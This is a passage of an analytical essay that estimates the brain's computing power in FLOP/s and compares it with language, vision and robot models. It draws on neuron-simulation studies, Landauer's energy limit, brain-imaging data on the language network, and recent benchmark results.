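| Linear classifier | 87.5% | 58.2% | 52.5% |
| One tree | 92.2% | 85.2% | 56.1% |
| 32 trees with the same inputs | 96.4% | 98.5% | 57.8% |
| Ordinary two-layer network as large as the 32 trees | 97.0% | 98.5% | 56.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. The tree clearly beat the linear classifier on the letters, but it was only a little better than chance on photographs of objects, and it had no advantage on one collection of small digit images. An ordinary network with about as many parameters as the single tree got 95.5% on the digits, so the tree shape limits what the units can do rather than adding power.

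The 32-tree model also needs every input to reach the cell 32 times. Jones and Kording cite anatomical evidence that an axon makes about four synapses on each neuron it contacts, so a real cell would probably fall between the one-tree and 32-tree models. The experiment shows that a tree of simple nonlinear units can do useful work, provided dendrites behave like those units and something trains them.

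The preprint *What can a neuron compute* (2026) comes closer to biology by using a detailed simulation of a rat layer 5 pyramidal cell, the same type of cell as in Beniaguev's experiment. Detailed simulations are difficult to train directly, so the preprint's method, TwinProp, works out how each synapse should change in strength and where on the dendrites it should sit by using a deep network that imitates the cell. Beniaguev had planned this approach in his thesis, which describes a first attempt to make a cell compute XOR.

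With this training, the simulated cell classified images and sounds much better than a point neuron. It also solved XOR and ten-bit parity (determining whether the number of active inputs among ten is odd or even). Its performance dropped markedly without the NMDA receptors or the dendritic structure. This is better evidence of useful complexity than any measure of how hard the cell is to imitate, because the features that make it hard to imitate also helped it perform the tasks.

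The preprint still leaves open how much computation the cell does, because ten-bit parity takes only nine XOR operations in a row, or about 135 FLOP at 15 FLOP each. The training method also had access to a complete copy of the cell and could move its synapses freely. It is unknown whether a living neuron could find such settings through its own learning.

Results are similar for a simulated Purkinje cell, the type that accounts for most of Dettmers's estimate. *Implementing feature binding through dendritic networks of a single neuron* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) divided the cell's fine dendrites into 24 branches and treated each as a unit. The cell could then recognise particular combinations of features, and even fire only when they arrived in a certain order. Inputs on the same branch had less effect together than the sum of their separate effects, whereas in pyramidal cells they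 often have more. Tang and colleagues conclude that dendrites expand what neurons can compute but may not replace the neuron as the basic unit. The model also has far fewer units than the convolutional network that Dettmers assumed for each cell.

These tasks all involved models, but there is now evidence from living animals that dendrites can act on their own. In July 2026, Noguchi and colleagues published a study in *Science* that used voltage imaging, which films electrical activity, to watch the dendrites of pyramidal cells in the hippocampus. *Dendrites compute independently of cell body* (Mesa, 2026) reports that a dendrite can record earlier events and anticipate later ones without relying on the cell body. Scientific American called the study the first direct evidence of such independent computing in animals. The study shows that branches carry separate signals, but not how much the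 brain would lose without them. According to *Individual Brain Cells Store Long-Term Memories Utilizing Independent Dendrites* (AZoLifeSciences, 2026), the next step is to build computational models that connect the dendrites' activity to learning and memory in whole circuits.

### Smaller models of the same cell

Two years after Beniaguev's group published its result, *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) described a model that imitates the group's cell with about a thousandth as many parameters as the group's network. Spieler and colleagues tested the model on the group's own data. Beniaguev's group had suspected that no much smaller network could imitate the cell.

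The seven-layer network has no memory, so every millisecond it recomputes the cell's state from a record of past input. The Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron instead keeps about 20 numbers that summarise the past, each fading at its own rate. Every millisecond, a small network with one hidden layer combines the new input with these numbers and updates them. The model then computes the cell's voltage and spike probability from the updated numbers. This design suits the problem better because a real neuron also carries its state forward, in its voltages and chemical concentrations.

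A second version, Branch-ELM, groups neighbouring inputs into 45 branches and adds up the inputs on each. Only the 45 sums go into the small network. This removes most of the remaining parameters, because the small network no longer needs a separate set of weights for each of the 1,278 inputs.

The table compares these models with others that Spieler and colleagues tested. The standard for a good fit, a score of 0.991, comes from Beniaguev's group. The last column is calculated by assuming two FLOP per parameter per millisecond and 10^11 such cells in the brain.

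| Model | Parameters | Spike score | FLOP/s for 10^11 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beniaguev's seven-layer network | about 10 million | 0.991 | 2×10^21 |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 | at least 0.991 | 5×10^19 |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 | at least 0.991 | 1×10^19 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | above 0.991 | 1.6×10^18 |
| Smaller Branch-ELM | 5,329 | 0.9915 | 1.1×10^18 |
| Leaky integrate-and-fire, a point neuron | 1,280 | 0.9117 | 2.6×10^17 |

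With about 10^4 parameters, simulating one cell takes 2×10^4 FLOP per millisecond, or 2×10^7 FLOP/s, so 10^11 cells take 2×10^18 FLOP/s. This is a thousand times less than the estimate from the seven-layer network, for the same cell and the same standard of accuracy. Counting only the 16 billion neurons of the cortex gives about 3×10^17 FLOP/s, which is below the high range.

The reduction came from a better choice of model, not from any new fact about the cell. The size of the seven-layer network was therefore a poor guide to the neuron's complexity. The new figure of 8,104 parameters replaces the old one as an upper bound on the number of parameters needed to imitate this cell, though an even smaller model may be enough.

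The simulated cell is clearly more complex than a point neuron. The point neuron in the last row makes about ten times as many ranking errors as the other models. When Spieler and colleagues removed the hidden layer from their small network, its performance fell significantly, and they found that an accurate fit needed between 10 and 20 memory values. Still, a few thousand parameters are enough to capture the nonlinear part of the cell's behaviour.

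The low figure also has weaknesses. Branch-ELM relies on information about which inputs are neighbours on the dendrites, and it did worse when the researchers ignored the order of the inputs. It models one rat cell, and human cells may need a larger model. Spieler and colleagues caution that the size a model needs depends on what counts as a good enough fit.

Nobody knows how closely a model must match a neuron to do that neuron's job in the brain. A score of 0.991 is one research group's standard, and that level of detail in a neuron's behavior may not matter to other neurons. The detailed simulations are themselves only approximately right. In *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale*, Ghafourpour, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained fast substitutes for simulations of human inhibitory neurons. Across three classes of cell, the substitutes' voltages differed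 from the simulations' by 2 to 3%, while the simulations' voltages differed from recordings of real cells by 13 to 24%. The corresponding errors in the number of spikes were 12 to 19% and 35 to 50%.

These cells received a current through an electrode instead of spikes at synapses, so the percentages don't carry over to Beniaguev's cell. They do show that a network can use parameters to copy the simulation's errors. A real cell's response also varies from one trial to the next. For one of the three classes, Ghafourpour and colleagues put this variability at 20% for whether the cell fires at all, more than ten times their substitute's error on that measure. So the brain probably doesn't depend on getting every spike exactly right, though some of the variation may come from inputs or internal states that the experimenters didn't control.

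Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, used recordings from many neurons at once to model each neuron's activity from its separate relationship with each of the others, ignoring any effect of particular combinations. These models, which are equivalent to simple artificial neurons, explained most of the variability in activity across several brain regions and species. This makes it less likely that most neurons usually perform complex computations on their inputs. But the unexplained variability could include the moments when dendrites matter most, and statistical relationships between recorded cells are not the same as the inputs at each synapse.

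Simulations of whole networks can test what is lost when the neurons are simplified. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a model of the mouse's primary visual cortex with 230,000 neurons, of which about 50,000 were biophysically detailed. A version made entirely of point neurons gave consistent results. This is evidence that detailed dendrites make little difference to the activity of such a network, at least for the measures that the modellers compared. It doesn't show that a mouse could see or learn as well with point neurons.

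### What a tree of dendrites adds

Carlsmith's toy example helps explain why small models can do so well. In it, ten dendritic branches raise the computation for a neuron only from 1,010 to 1,120 FLOP, because most of the computation is adding up the inputs, which any model has to do.

The most elaborate tree would join the inputs in pairs, then join the results in pairs, and so on down to the cell body, as in Jones and Kording's model. Joining 1,000 inputs this way takes 999 junctions. If each junction makes one addition and applies a nonlinear step of ten FLOP, the total is 10,989 FLOP, about 11 times the point neuron's total. If dendrites only combine their inputs in a tree, they can't raise an estimate from 10^15 FLOP/s to 10^21.

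Carlsmith points out that this argument no longer holds for a program that adds up inputs only when spikes arrive. At one spike per second per input, such a program needs on average 11 FLOP per millisecond, one for the active input and ten for the cell's threshold. If it must also evaluate ten branches every millisecond, the total rises to 121 FLOP, and with 999 junctions to about 11,000. For 10^11 cells, the three totals are about 10^15, 10^16 and 10^18 FLOP/s. In the last case, the dendrites multiply the computation by about a thousand, although the tree is no more complicated than before.

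The program may avoid some of this work. In a balanced tree with 1,000 inputs, a spike passes through only ten junctions on its way to the cell body. Updating those ten takes about 110 FLOP, so the whole brain would need about 10^16 FLOP/s. But this shortcut works only if the rest of the tree doesn't change. The current through NMDA receptors lasts tens of milliseconds, so a branch can keep changing long after its last spike. Beniaguev's cell also receives about 16 spikes per millisecond spread over all its branches, so few branches go long without being disturbed.

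Branch-ELM, a model known to be accurate, shows how much computation skipping can save. About 4,500 of its 8,104 parameters are synaptic weights, which a program needs only when a spike arrives. The other 3,600 or so belong mostly to the small network that updates the memory every millisecond. Running only these takes about 7×10^17 FLOP/s for 10^11 cells, which is less than half of the full figure but still several hundred times more than simple point neurons need. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) puts a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron at 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond, or 4×10^14 to 4×10^15 FLOP/s for the same number of cells.

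How often dendrites must be updated therefore matters more than how many branches they have. If a cell's dendrites have to be recomputed a thousand times per second, a figure near 10^18 is reasonable for imitating every neuron in the brain. If most dendrites do something important only occasionally, the figure could be much closer to Carlsmith's 10^15, and neither case leads to 10^21.

### The energy limit

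Physics sets a limit on computation that does not depend on how neurons work or on what language models can do. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a device that erases one bit of information must release at least a certain amount of heat. The minimum is

E = k × T × ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. Body temperature is about 310 kelvins, so erasing one bit takes at least 1.38×10^-23 × 310 × 0.693, or about 3×10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which is 20 joules per second. Dividing 20 by 3×10^-21 gives about 7×10^21 erasures per second, if the brain spent all its energy on erasing bits and did so perfectly.

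Converting this to FLOP/s requires assuming how many bits the brain would have to erase to do the work of one FLOP. At one bit per FLOP, the ceiling is 7×10^21 FLOP/s. But a computer chip builds each FLOP out of many simpler logical operations, most of which discard information. If the brain's equivalent of a FLOP erased 100 bits, the ceiling would be 7×10^19 FLOP/s.

| Claimed capacity | Minimum power at one bit per FLOP | Share of the brain's 20 watts |
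|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP/s | 0.003 watts | 0.015% |
| 10^21 FLOP/s | 3 watts | 15% |
| 10^22 FLOP/s | 30 watts | 150% |
| 10^25 FLOP/s | 30,000 watts | 150,000% |

A capacity of 10^21 is barely possible by this measure, though the brain also needs energy to move signals over long distances and keep its cells alive. A capacity of 10^25 would need 1,500 times the power the brain uses. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of 10^25 for the chemistry of metabolism can therefore only be the computing power needed for a simulation, unless the brain computes without erasing bits.

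A simulation can exceed this limit because a computer has to calculate things that happen by themselves in nature. The molecules in a glass of water collide constantly without using any power, since the water is in balance with its surroundings. A computer simulating the collisions has to calculate each one and overwrite the old positions with new ones, which erases information. The same is true of most molecules in a neuron.

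Exceeding the limit would require reversible computation. Landauer's principle applies to erasing information, so a machine that never discards any could in theory use much less energy per operation. It would have to keep enough information at each step to reconstruct the previous one, and it would clear its memory by running the calculation backwards instead of erasing the intermediate results. Such a machine has no fixed minimum energy, so a brain that worked this way could exceed 7×10^21 operations per second on 20 watts.

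Nothing known about neurons suggests that they compute reversibly. A reversible computer has to avoid losing information or energy, and neurons lose both. When a spike opens a channel, ions flow through the membrane and their stored energy turns into heat, and the cell then uses more energy to pump them back. Synapses often fail to release their chemicals when a spike arrives, apparently at random. A neuron also reduces thousands of inputs to a single series of spikes, from which nobody could reconstruct the inputs.

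Carlsmith uses this limit as one of his four methods but does not consider it conclusive. He found some of the arguments for it persuasive, including some that don't rely directly on Landauer's principle. Several of the experts he consulted were quite confident in these arguments, though others were not. The limit is strong evidence against a capacity of 10^25 but only weak evidence against 10^21, which is about a seventh of the limit.

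### Experiments that could settle it

Beniaguev has proposed testing what a neuron can do more directly, by training a real one to classify digits. Experimenters would turn each image into a pattern of activity at the cell's synapses, change the strength of those synapses during training, and read the answer from whether the cell fires. The simulated cell in *What can a neuron compute* has done something similar, but a living cell would have to learn through its own mechanisms, and the result would not depend on the accuracy of a simulation.

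A good score alone would prove little, since Jones and Kording's linear classifier got 87.5% on the hardest pair of digits. The cell would have to do clearly better than a point neuron with the same inputs, and it should lose that advantage when experimenters block its dendritic spikes. If it passed both tests, the smallest artificial network with the same score would give a rough measure of the useful computation the cell had done.

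That measure could still be low. Jones and Kording's single tree has 2,047 parameters and needs about 4,000 FLOP per image to get 92.2%. If every neuron in the brain did this much computation ten times per second, the total would be 4×10^15 FLOP/s. To support an estimate of 10^21 FLOP/s, a neuron would have to do something that takes an artificial network about 10^10 FLOP/s, such as classifying one photograph per second as well as the image classifier ResNet-152. No experiment, even in simulation, has come close to showing that a neuron can do this.

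Failure would be harder to interpret, because the cell might be capable of the task but unable to learn it in a dish, without the signals it would get from the rest of the brain. Success would show that a neuron can do such work, but a cell that can separate digits when experimenters control all its synapses might normally do much simpler calculations in the brain.

Testing networks would help with this second problem. In his thesis, Beniaguev also proposes building networks of realistic neurons, training them on a series of tasks and seeing which biological features matter for which abilities. Researchers could then replace the detailed cells with Branch-ELM neurons or point neurons and retrain the network. If a network of point neurons needed a thousand times as many cells to do as well, each detailed cell would do the work of about a thousand point neurons. If it needed only a few more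 cells, most of the detail would not matter for performance.

Such tests would have to include learning, because dendrites may be useful mainly for that. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (Wilmes, Pfister and colleagues, 2026) reviews models in which separate compartments allow a synapse to compare what the cell did with what it should have done. The synapse can then correct itself using only local information, in a process that approximates how engineers train deep networks. A simulation without the compartments might reproduce a trained brain's behaviour well and still be unable to learn. Blocking NMDA receptors in an animal would not separate the dendrites' role in learning from their role in producing behaviour already learned, because many synapses also need these receptors to change their strength.

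The shape of dendrites may also matter for wiring. *Of mice and men* reconstructs human and mouse cortex on a computer and finds that human neurons form more complex networks even though they are more thinly spread. It links this to the denser branching around their cell bodies. The branching is useful here because it determines which cells can connect. A model can include that benefit in its list of connections, without any extra FLOP to simulate the branches.

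## Do language models cover enough of what the brain does?

While someone writes a sentence, their brain also processes what they see, moves their fingers and keeps them upright. A language model only produces text. Someone who defends a high estimate can therefore object that the model should be compared with only the part of the brain that handles language.

### The size of the language network

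In *The Extended Language Network*, Wolna, Wright and colleagues (2026) measured this part in 772 people. Participants read English sentences and lists of made-up words in an MRI scanner, and the researchers looked for areas that responded more strongly to the sentences. Subtracting the response to the made-up words removes activity that comes merely from seeing letters. Smaller groups also listened to speech and did a hard spatial memory task. Most of the areas responded to both written and spoken language but hardly at all to the memory task.

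The language network took up 22.1 cubic centimetres on average. Wolna and colleagues put this at about 3.5% of the brain's grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the synapses, but their own average for total grey matter gives a figure closer to 2.3%. The core areas in the left hemisphere took up 15.2 cubic centimetres and their counterparts on the right took up 3.6. The network's size varies a lot from person to person.

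Volume is only a rough guide to computation, because brain tissue varies in how densely packed and how active it is. The scans would also miss any area that is equally active for sentences and made-up words. To favour the objection, suppose that only 1% of the brain's computation goes into language. The table compares that 1% with a language model running at 10^13 FLOP/s.

| Whole brain | 1% of the brain | Ratio to the model |
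|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^13 FLOP/s | 1 |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | 10^16 FLOP/s | 1,000 |
| 10^21 FLOP/s | 10^19 FLOP/s | 1 million |
| 10^25 FLOP/s | 10^23 FLOP/s | 10 billion |

The objection is therefore correct, but it removes only two of the eight orders of magnitude between the model and a brain at 10^21. With a share of 3.5%, the ratios would be 3.5 times larger. To close the gap, language would have to take up a hundred-millionth of the brain, or about 1,000 of its 10^11 neurons. For a brain at 10^18, the figure would be about a million neurons. Even the larger number is far too few.

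The same reasoning gives a rough figure for a machine that does everything a brain does. If language is 1% of the work and takes 10^13 FLOP/s, all of the work takes 10^15 FLOP/s. This assumes that the other 99% is no harder for a machine than language is, relative to its share of the brain, but seeing and moving might well be harder.

### Synapses as parameters

Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, did a similar calculation in 2022 with parameters instead of FLOP/s. He multiplied the cortex's 16 billion neurons by 1,000 synapses each and counted each synapse as one parameter, which gives 16 trillion parameters. Broca's and Wernicke's areas, the classical language regions, cover about 3 of the roughly 50 areas on a standard map of the cortex, or 6%. He thought that share might be a little high and settled on 400 to 700 million neurons for language, or 400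 to 700 billion parameters. Google's largest language model at the time, PaLM, had 540 billion parameters.

The figure of 3.5% from Wolna and colleagues would give 560 billion parameters, very close to the size of PaLM. Millidge concluded that language models were already about as large as the brain's language areas, and that their abilities were also within about a factor of ten of human abilities.

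This calculation can't be used against the single-neuron complexity argument, because it assumes that each synapse is equivalent to one parameter. Millidge thought that the neuron's other adjustable properties would add perhaps five parameters to the thousand or more in its synapses, but he said he had no good model of what dendrites add. The match in size also depended on when the comparison was made. Mistral Large 3 is a better model than PaLM and uses less than a tenth as many parameters for each token.

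The method did less well for the senses. Millidge assigned about 30% of the cortex to vision, or 3 to 5 trillion parameters, while the image models of 2022 mostly had between 100 million and a few billion. By his rule they should have been far worse than people, but they seemed fairly close to human performance. Hearing takes up about 7% of the cortex, or roughly a trillion parameters, yet OpenAI's Whisper, with fewer than two billion parameters, transcribed speech almost as well as people.

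Millidge suggested two explanations. Artificial networks may be more efficient at these tasks, partly because an image model can apply one set of weights to every part of a picture, while the brain needs separate synapses for each part. If so, the number of synapses overstates what a machine needs. Or the brain may be doing something much harder, such as following and predicting a moving scene. In that case, the models had not yet matched human vision, and their size is weak evidence of what matching it would take.

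### Code and reasoning use more of the brain

The language network is the right comparison for fluent prose, but not for everything that language models do. Evelina Fedorenko, the senior researcher in the 2026 study, has spent 15 years gathering evidence for the network. Quanta Magazine's *The Polyglot Neuroscientist Resolving How the Brain Parses Language* (2025) reports that the network stores the mappings between words and their meanings. In an excerpt published by the McGovern Institute (2025), Fedorenko calls it "basically a glorified parser" and says that thinking happens outside it.

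When people read computer code, for example, they rely on the multiple demand network, a set of brain areas that also becomes active when they solve maths problems or crosswords, according to the McGovern Institute's *To the brain, reading computer code is not the same as reading*. Code uses somewhat different parts of this network than maths and logic do. Anna Ivanova, who led the study, concluded that understanding code is distinct from both language and mathematics.

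A model that writes programs and proves theorems should therefore be compared with the language network, the multiple demand network and any other regions people use for that work. Many mathematicians picture shapes, for instance, which probably involves the visual cortex. Nobody knows the total share, but suppose it is a fifth of the brain. A brain at 10^21 FLOP/s would then use 2×10^20 FLOP/s on a proof, which is 100,000 times the roughly 2×10^15 FLOP/s that GPT-6 Astra used on Erdős's problems. The ratio would be 5,000 if only 1% of the brain counted and 500,000 if all of it did. Counting only the regions used for hard reasoning thus lowers the whole-brain ratio by a factor closer to 5 than to 100.

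### Moravec's paradox

The rest of the brain's work may be the most demanding part. Hans Moravec, the roboticist who estimated the brain at 10^14 calculations per second, wrote in 1988 that it is comparatively easy to make a computer perform like an adult on an intelligence test, but very hard to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that people find seeing and walking easier than algebra because these abilities evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is recent.

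If that is right, language models may have succeeded at the tasks that need the least computation. The brain's anatomy gives this some support. Vision alone takes up roughly a fifth to a third of the cortex, several times as much as language, and the cerebellum, which helps control movement, contains most of the brain's neurons.

But a task can be hard to program without taking much computation. Ants have only about 250,000 neurons, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) note in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, but they can walk quickly over rough ground, remember paths and find their way. If each neuron took 2×10^10 FLOP/s, the computation needed to run the seven-layer network that imitates a rat neuron, an ant's nervous system would take 5×10^15 FLOP/s. That is 200,000 times less than 10^21, and it is probably too high, because ant neurons are probably simpler than the rat cell. If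 the human brain instead runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, the same rate per neuron would give the ant only 2.5×10^9. On either estimate, walking and navigating don't require anything near 10^21. Human hands do much more than ants' legs, so we can't conclude the same about all movement.

### Vision models and robots

Vision models have grown since Millidge's comparison, but they still take little compute to run compared with the high estimates for the brain. DINOv3, which Meta released in August 2025, is one of the largest general-purpose vision models. It has about 7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.7 billion unlabelled images. Other programs can use its output to help recognise objects, trace their outlines and judge their distance.

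The model cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and treats each patch like a token. An image of 512 by 512 pixels has 1,024 patches, so by the two-FLOP rule it takes about 1.4×10^13 FLOP. At ten images per second, that is 1.4×10^14 FLOP/s. If 30% of the brain works on vision, a brain at 10^21 FLOP/s uses about two million times as much. Human vision does more than the model, since people also follow moving objects, guess what will happen next and cope with almost any lighting, but this extra work would have to take an enormous amount of computing to account for the gap.

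Robots are further behind. In February 2025 the American company Figure presented Helix, a system for controlling humanoid robots. One model, with 7 billion parameters, interprets camera images and spoken instructions seven to nine times per second, and another, with 80 million parameters, adjusts the robot's joints 200 times per second. Figure showed two robots putting away groceries that they had not handled in training. In January 2026 it showed a newer version emptying and refilling a dishwasher. The company Physical Intelligence reported in April 2025 that its model π0.5, which has a few billion parameters, could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen, although it often made mistakes.

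If the larger Helix model processes 500 tokens each time it runs, which is a guess, it needs about 6×10^13 FLOP/s. The smaller model might bring the total close to 10^14 FLOP/s. A robot that carries its own computer can't use much more than ten or twenty times that. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a robot computer released in August 2025, peaks at about 2×10^15 operations per second, and only with low-precision numbers.

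The companies chose these demonstrations themselves, and robots are still slower and clumsier than people at most housework. The demonstrations don't refute a claim that human dexterity requires 10^18 FLOP/s, because no robot has human dexterity yet. They don't support the claim either, because a robot may be clumsy for reasons other than too small a computer, such as scarce training data, a poor sense of touch in its hands or bad software. A better test would be to run a robot's model in a large data centre and see whether its hands become more skilful, although the delay in sending signals back and forth would complicate the result.

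### The case for a much larger brain figure

Ari Allyn-Feuer, who works on AI in drug development, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, make one of the fullest arguments that Carlsmith's best guess for the brain's computing power is too low. In their essay, written in 2023 for an Open Philanthropy contest, they estimate a 0.4% chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043, which they get by multiplying the probabilities of ten necessary steps. By "transformative AGI" they mean AI that can do nearly all valuable work for $25 an hour or less.

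For the brain, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders arrive at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. They begin with 10^15 to 10^16 and make two changes:

- They multiply by about 1,000 because a real neuron is more complex than an artificial one. Their evidence is the network of about 1,000 units that Beniaguev's group needed to imitate a pyramidal cell.
- They multiply by about 100 because a neuron computes while it "decides" whether to fire, which it can do some 100 times per second, and not only on the one occasion per second when it does fire. Counting only spikes, they argue, is like estimating the size of a file by counting the 1s.

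The factor of 1,000 looks too high. Branch-ELM, the reduced neuron model, imitates the same simulated cell with only about six parameters per input. Using six instead of 1,000 lowers the estimate to between 6×10^17 and 6×10^18 FLOP/s. The factor of 100 is harder to dismiss because nobody has established how often a program has to recompute a neuron between spikes.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give an 80% chance that AGI will need between a ten-thousandth of the brain's computation and ten thousand times as much. They also list reasons why it might need less. For example, a person working in a call centre can't switch off their visual cortex or athletic reflexes, but an AI doing the same job could do without them. The objection about the brain's other tasks is therefore also a reason why many useful machines might need less computation than a brain, since they won't have to do everything it does.

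The brain figure matters to their forecast because it affects the estimated cost of AGI. They assumed that an H100 delivers 10^15 useful FLOP/s for $2.50 an hour, so a machine at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s would cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour. To match human wages, AGI would probably have to run on a thousandth of the brain's computation or less, and they found it hard to give that a probability above 20%. Language models now do some highly skilled work at far below 10^18 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the higher brain figure, but they don't yet do nearly all valuable work, so the forecast is still open.

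### Their examples, three years later

In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used the examples of walking, simulating a worm, driving and reading medical scans to show how much AI still could not do. They called language models impressive but "woefully unreliable".

Driving has changed the most. The essay listed 31 predictions about self-driving cars, most of which had proved too optimistic, and noted that investors were giving up. It did say in a footnote that commercial success this decade would not be a surprise. One of its two writers regularly rode in driverless cars from Cruise, which later lost its California permit after an accident and closed its taxi service. But by February 2026 Waymo, Google's sister company, was giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week without a driver in the car. In a study of 56.7 million miles, Waymo's researchers found about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries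 than human drivers would have had on the same roads. Staff can advise a car remotely when it gets stuck, and Waymo serves only certain cities, so its cars do not yet drive everywhere a person could.

Waymo doesn't say how much compute its cars use, but a car's power supply limits it. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, according to the essay. A car computing at 10^21 FLOP/s would need a million of these chips and 700 megawatts, the output of a large power station. Even 10^18 FLOP/s would take a thousand chips and 700 kilowatts, far more than a car could supply to its computer. Driving in a modern city therefore requires much less than 10^18 FLOP/s.

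Robots have also become better at walking. In April 2025, humanoid robots ran a half marathon in Beijing alongside people. The fastest finished in 2 hours and 40 minutes, with several battery changes and human helpers running beside it, and many of the others fell or dropped out. They still run worse than a fit person, but much better than the essay's state of the art for one kind of robot, which was tripping on flat floors.

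After more than a decade of work, the OpenWorm project's simulated *C. elegans* still could not crawl or eat. In December 2024, a team in Beijing published a simulation of the worm's nervous system and body that moves in a realistic zigzag towards food. The team had fitted the connection strengths to data. Neither result is much evidence about compute, because a nervous system of 302 neurons would need only about 6×10^12 FLOP/s even at the rate of the seven-layer network, and any modern graphics processor can manage that. OpenWorm lacked measurements of how the neurons affect each other, so the example shows that an emulation can fail because of missing data.

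Radiologists still have their jobs, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected, although Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them. AI has become more useful to them. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, breast screening with AI found 29% more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists and reduced readings by 44%. The radiologists still made the decisions. Much of their work is talking to other doctors and recognising rare conditions after seeing a single case, and a bigger computer would not obviously help with either.

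The essay concludes from all these cases that "something fundamental is missing on the algorithm side". This is an argument about software, and the essay makes it in a separate step from the one about compute. Someone could accept every example and still believe that a machine with the right software would need only 10^15 FLOP/s.

### Where models still fall short

Language models are also still unreliable in ways that few skilled people are, most clearly when they have to work on a task for hours, keep track of what they have tried and detect that a plan isn't working.

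In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took 813 hours to finish *Pokémon Blue*, a game that children usually complete in about 30 hours. Its second run took 406 hours. It also had help from software that described the screen and stored its notes. The internet is full of advice on this game, so an unfamiliar one would have been a harder test.

Office work on a computer shows how quickly such gaps can narrow and how much depends on the length of the task. OSWorld tests whether a model can operate ordinary programs by looking at the screen and using a mouse and keyboard. When it appeared in April 2024, people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model 12%. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4 on a corrected version. But most of these tasks take a person only minutes. The Remote Labor Index, published in October 2025, used 240 complete freelance projects, such as designing a product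 or producing an animation, which took professionals about 29 hours on average. The best AI agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them, though newer systems have probably improved on that.

Using more compute helped close the gap on ARC-AGI-1, a set of small visual puzzles that require working out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% at one setting and 88% with 172 times as much compute. At the higher setting, each puzzle cost an estimated $4,500. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90% for under $12 per puzzle.

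If a dollar buys 5×10^17 FLOP, o3 used about 2×10^21 FLOP on a puzzle and GPT-5.2 Pro about 6×10^18. A brain running at 10^21 FLOP/s would do that much computation in two seconds and six thousandths of a second, respectively. People usually need a minute or more, so both models used far less compute than the high estimates imply a person uses. Extra compute did raise the score, but GPT-5.2 Pro later scored slightly higher than o3 with almost 400 times less.

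More compute helped less reliably on harder problems. Epoch AI's extra attempts at Erdős problems added only three to the number Astra had solved. A model may repeat the same mistake across attempts, and without feedback on its errors, a longer attempt only gives it more time to pursue a bad idea. Better training, better tools and a way to check the work have often helped more than extra compute.

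Language models have closed some gaps with the brain without a millionfold increase in the computing power used to run them. A defender of a high estimate could say that the remaining gaps are the tasks that need 10^21 FLOP/s, and nothing yet rules this out for all of them.

### Is the brain better because it is bigger?

In 2023, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, considered another version of the objection. He had argued that 10^14 FLOP/s was a very conservative upper limit on the computing power needed for an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. A critic replied that GPT-3 was comparable only to the language areas of the cortex. As Byrnes describes this view, the brain's much greater size is the "secret sauce" of human intelligence, and the brain should be compared with a vastly larger successor to GPT-3.

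Byrnes answered with a rough calculation. He assumed that a thought takes 0.3 seconds and that a tenth of the cortex does the kind of work GPT-3 does. At 10^14 FLOP/s for the cortex, that is 3×10^12 FLOP per thought. He estimated that GPT-3 uses a tenth as much to run forwards once, which produces a token, and backwards once, which is the step in which a network learns. His figure for GPT-3 seems too low, since by the usual rule the two passes take about 10^12 FLOP, or a third as much as a thought. Either way, the brain doesn't seem to get more thinking out of each operation than GPT-3 does. If the cortex ran at 10^21 FLOP/s, each thought would take 30 million times as much computation as GPT-3's two passes.

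He also doubted that the brain's size reflects how much it knows, because large parts of it may store the same thing many times over. Like Millidge, he gave the example of the visual cortex, which probably has to learn to detect edges separately for each part of the visual field. He thought people are better than language models at working out how to do things they don't yet know how to do, and he attributed this to differences in learning methods and built-in tendencies.

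His critics reasonably answered that he had assumed what he needed to prove. To estimate how much information the brain stores, he assumed that a language model from 2022 already held nearly all the information in the brain's language areas. A large network may also help with learning from few examples, even if a smaller one could store what was learned.

Progress since then fits Byrnes's view better, at least for the compute needed to run a model. Mistral Large 3 uses about a quarter of GPT-3's compute per token and is far more capable. But it has almost four times as many total parameters as GPT-3, so size may still matter for how much knowledge a model can store.

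Even if the brain is more capable because it is larger, the high estimates don't follow. Millidge put the whole brain at 10 to 30 trillion parameters. A language model with 30 trillion parameters, all of them active, would need 6×10^13 FLOP per token. That is 2×10^14 FLOP/s at speaking pace and 6×10^15 FLOP/s at 100 tokens per second. An estimate of 10^18 FLOP/s or more again requires assuming that each synapse or neuron does much more than its artificial counterpart.

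## Does the comparison come out differently for training and learning?

A language model normally learns nothing while it runs, but a brain learns and works at the same time, with the same cells. Comparing a brain with a running model therefore leaves out the model's training.

Training compute is a total, so the comparable figure for a brain is its lifetime compute, which is its rate multiplied by the time it has spent learning. A brain running at 10^16 FLOP/s, for example, would take about a year to reach the 3×10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3.

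Thirty years, or about 10^9 seconds, is long enough to include a doctor's or a mathematician's education. The exact period matters little, because counting just the first five years, by which time most children speak fluently, lowers the total only by a factor of six.

### Six FLOP per parameter

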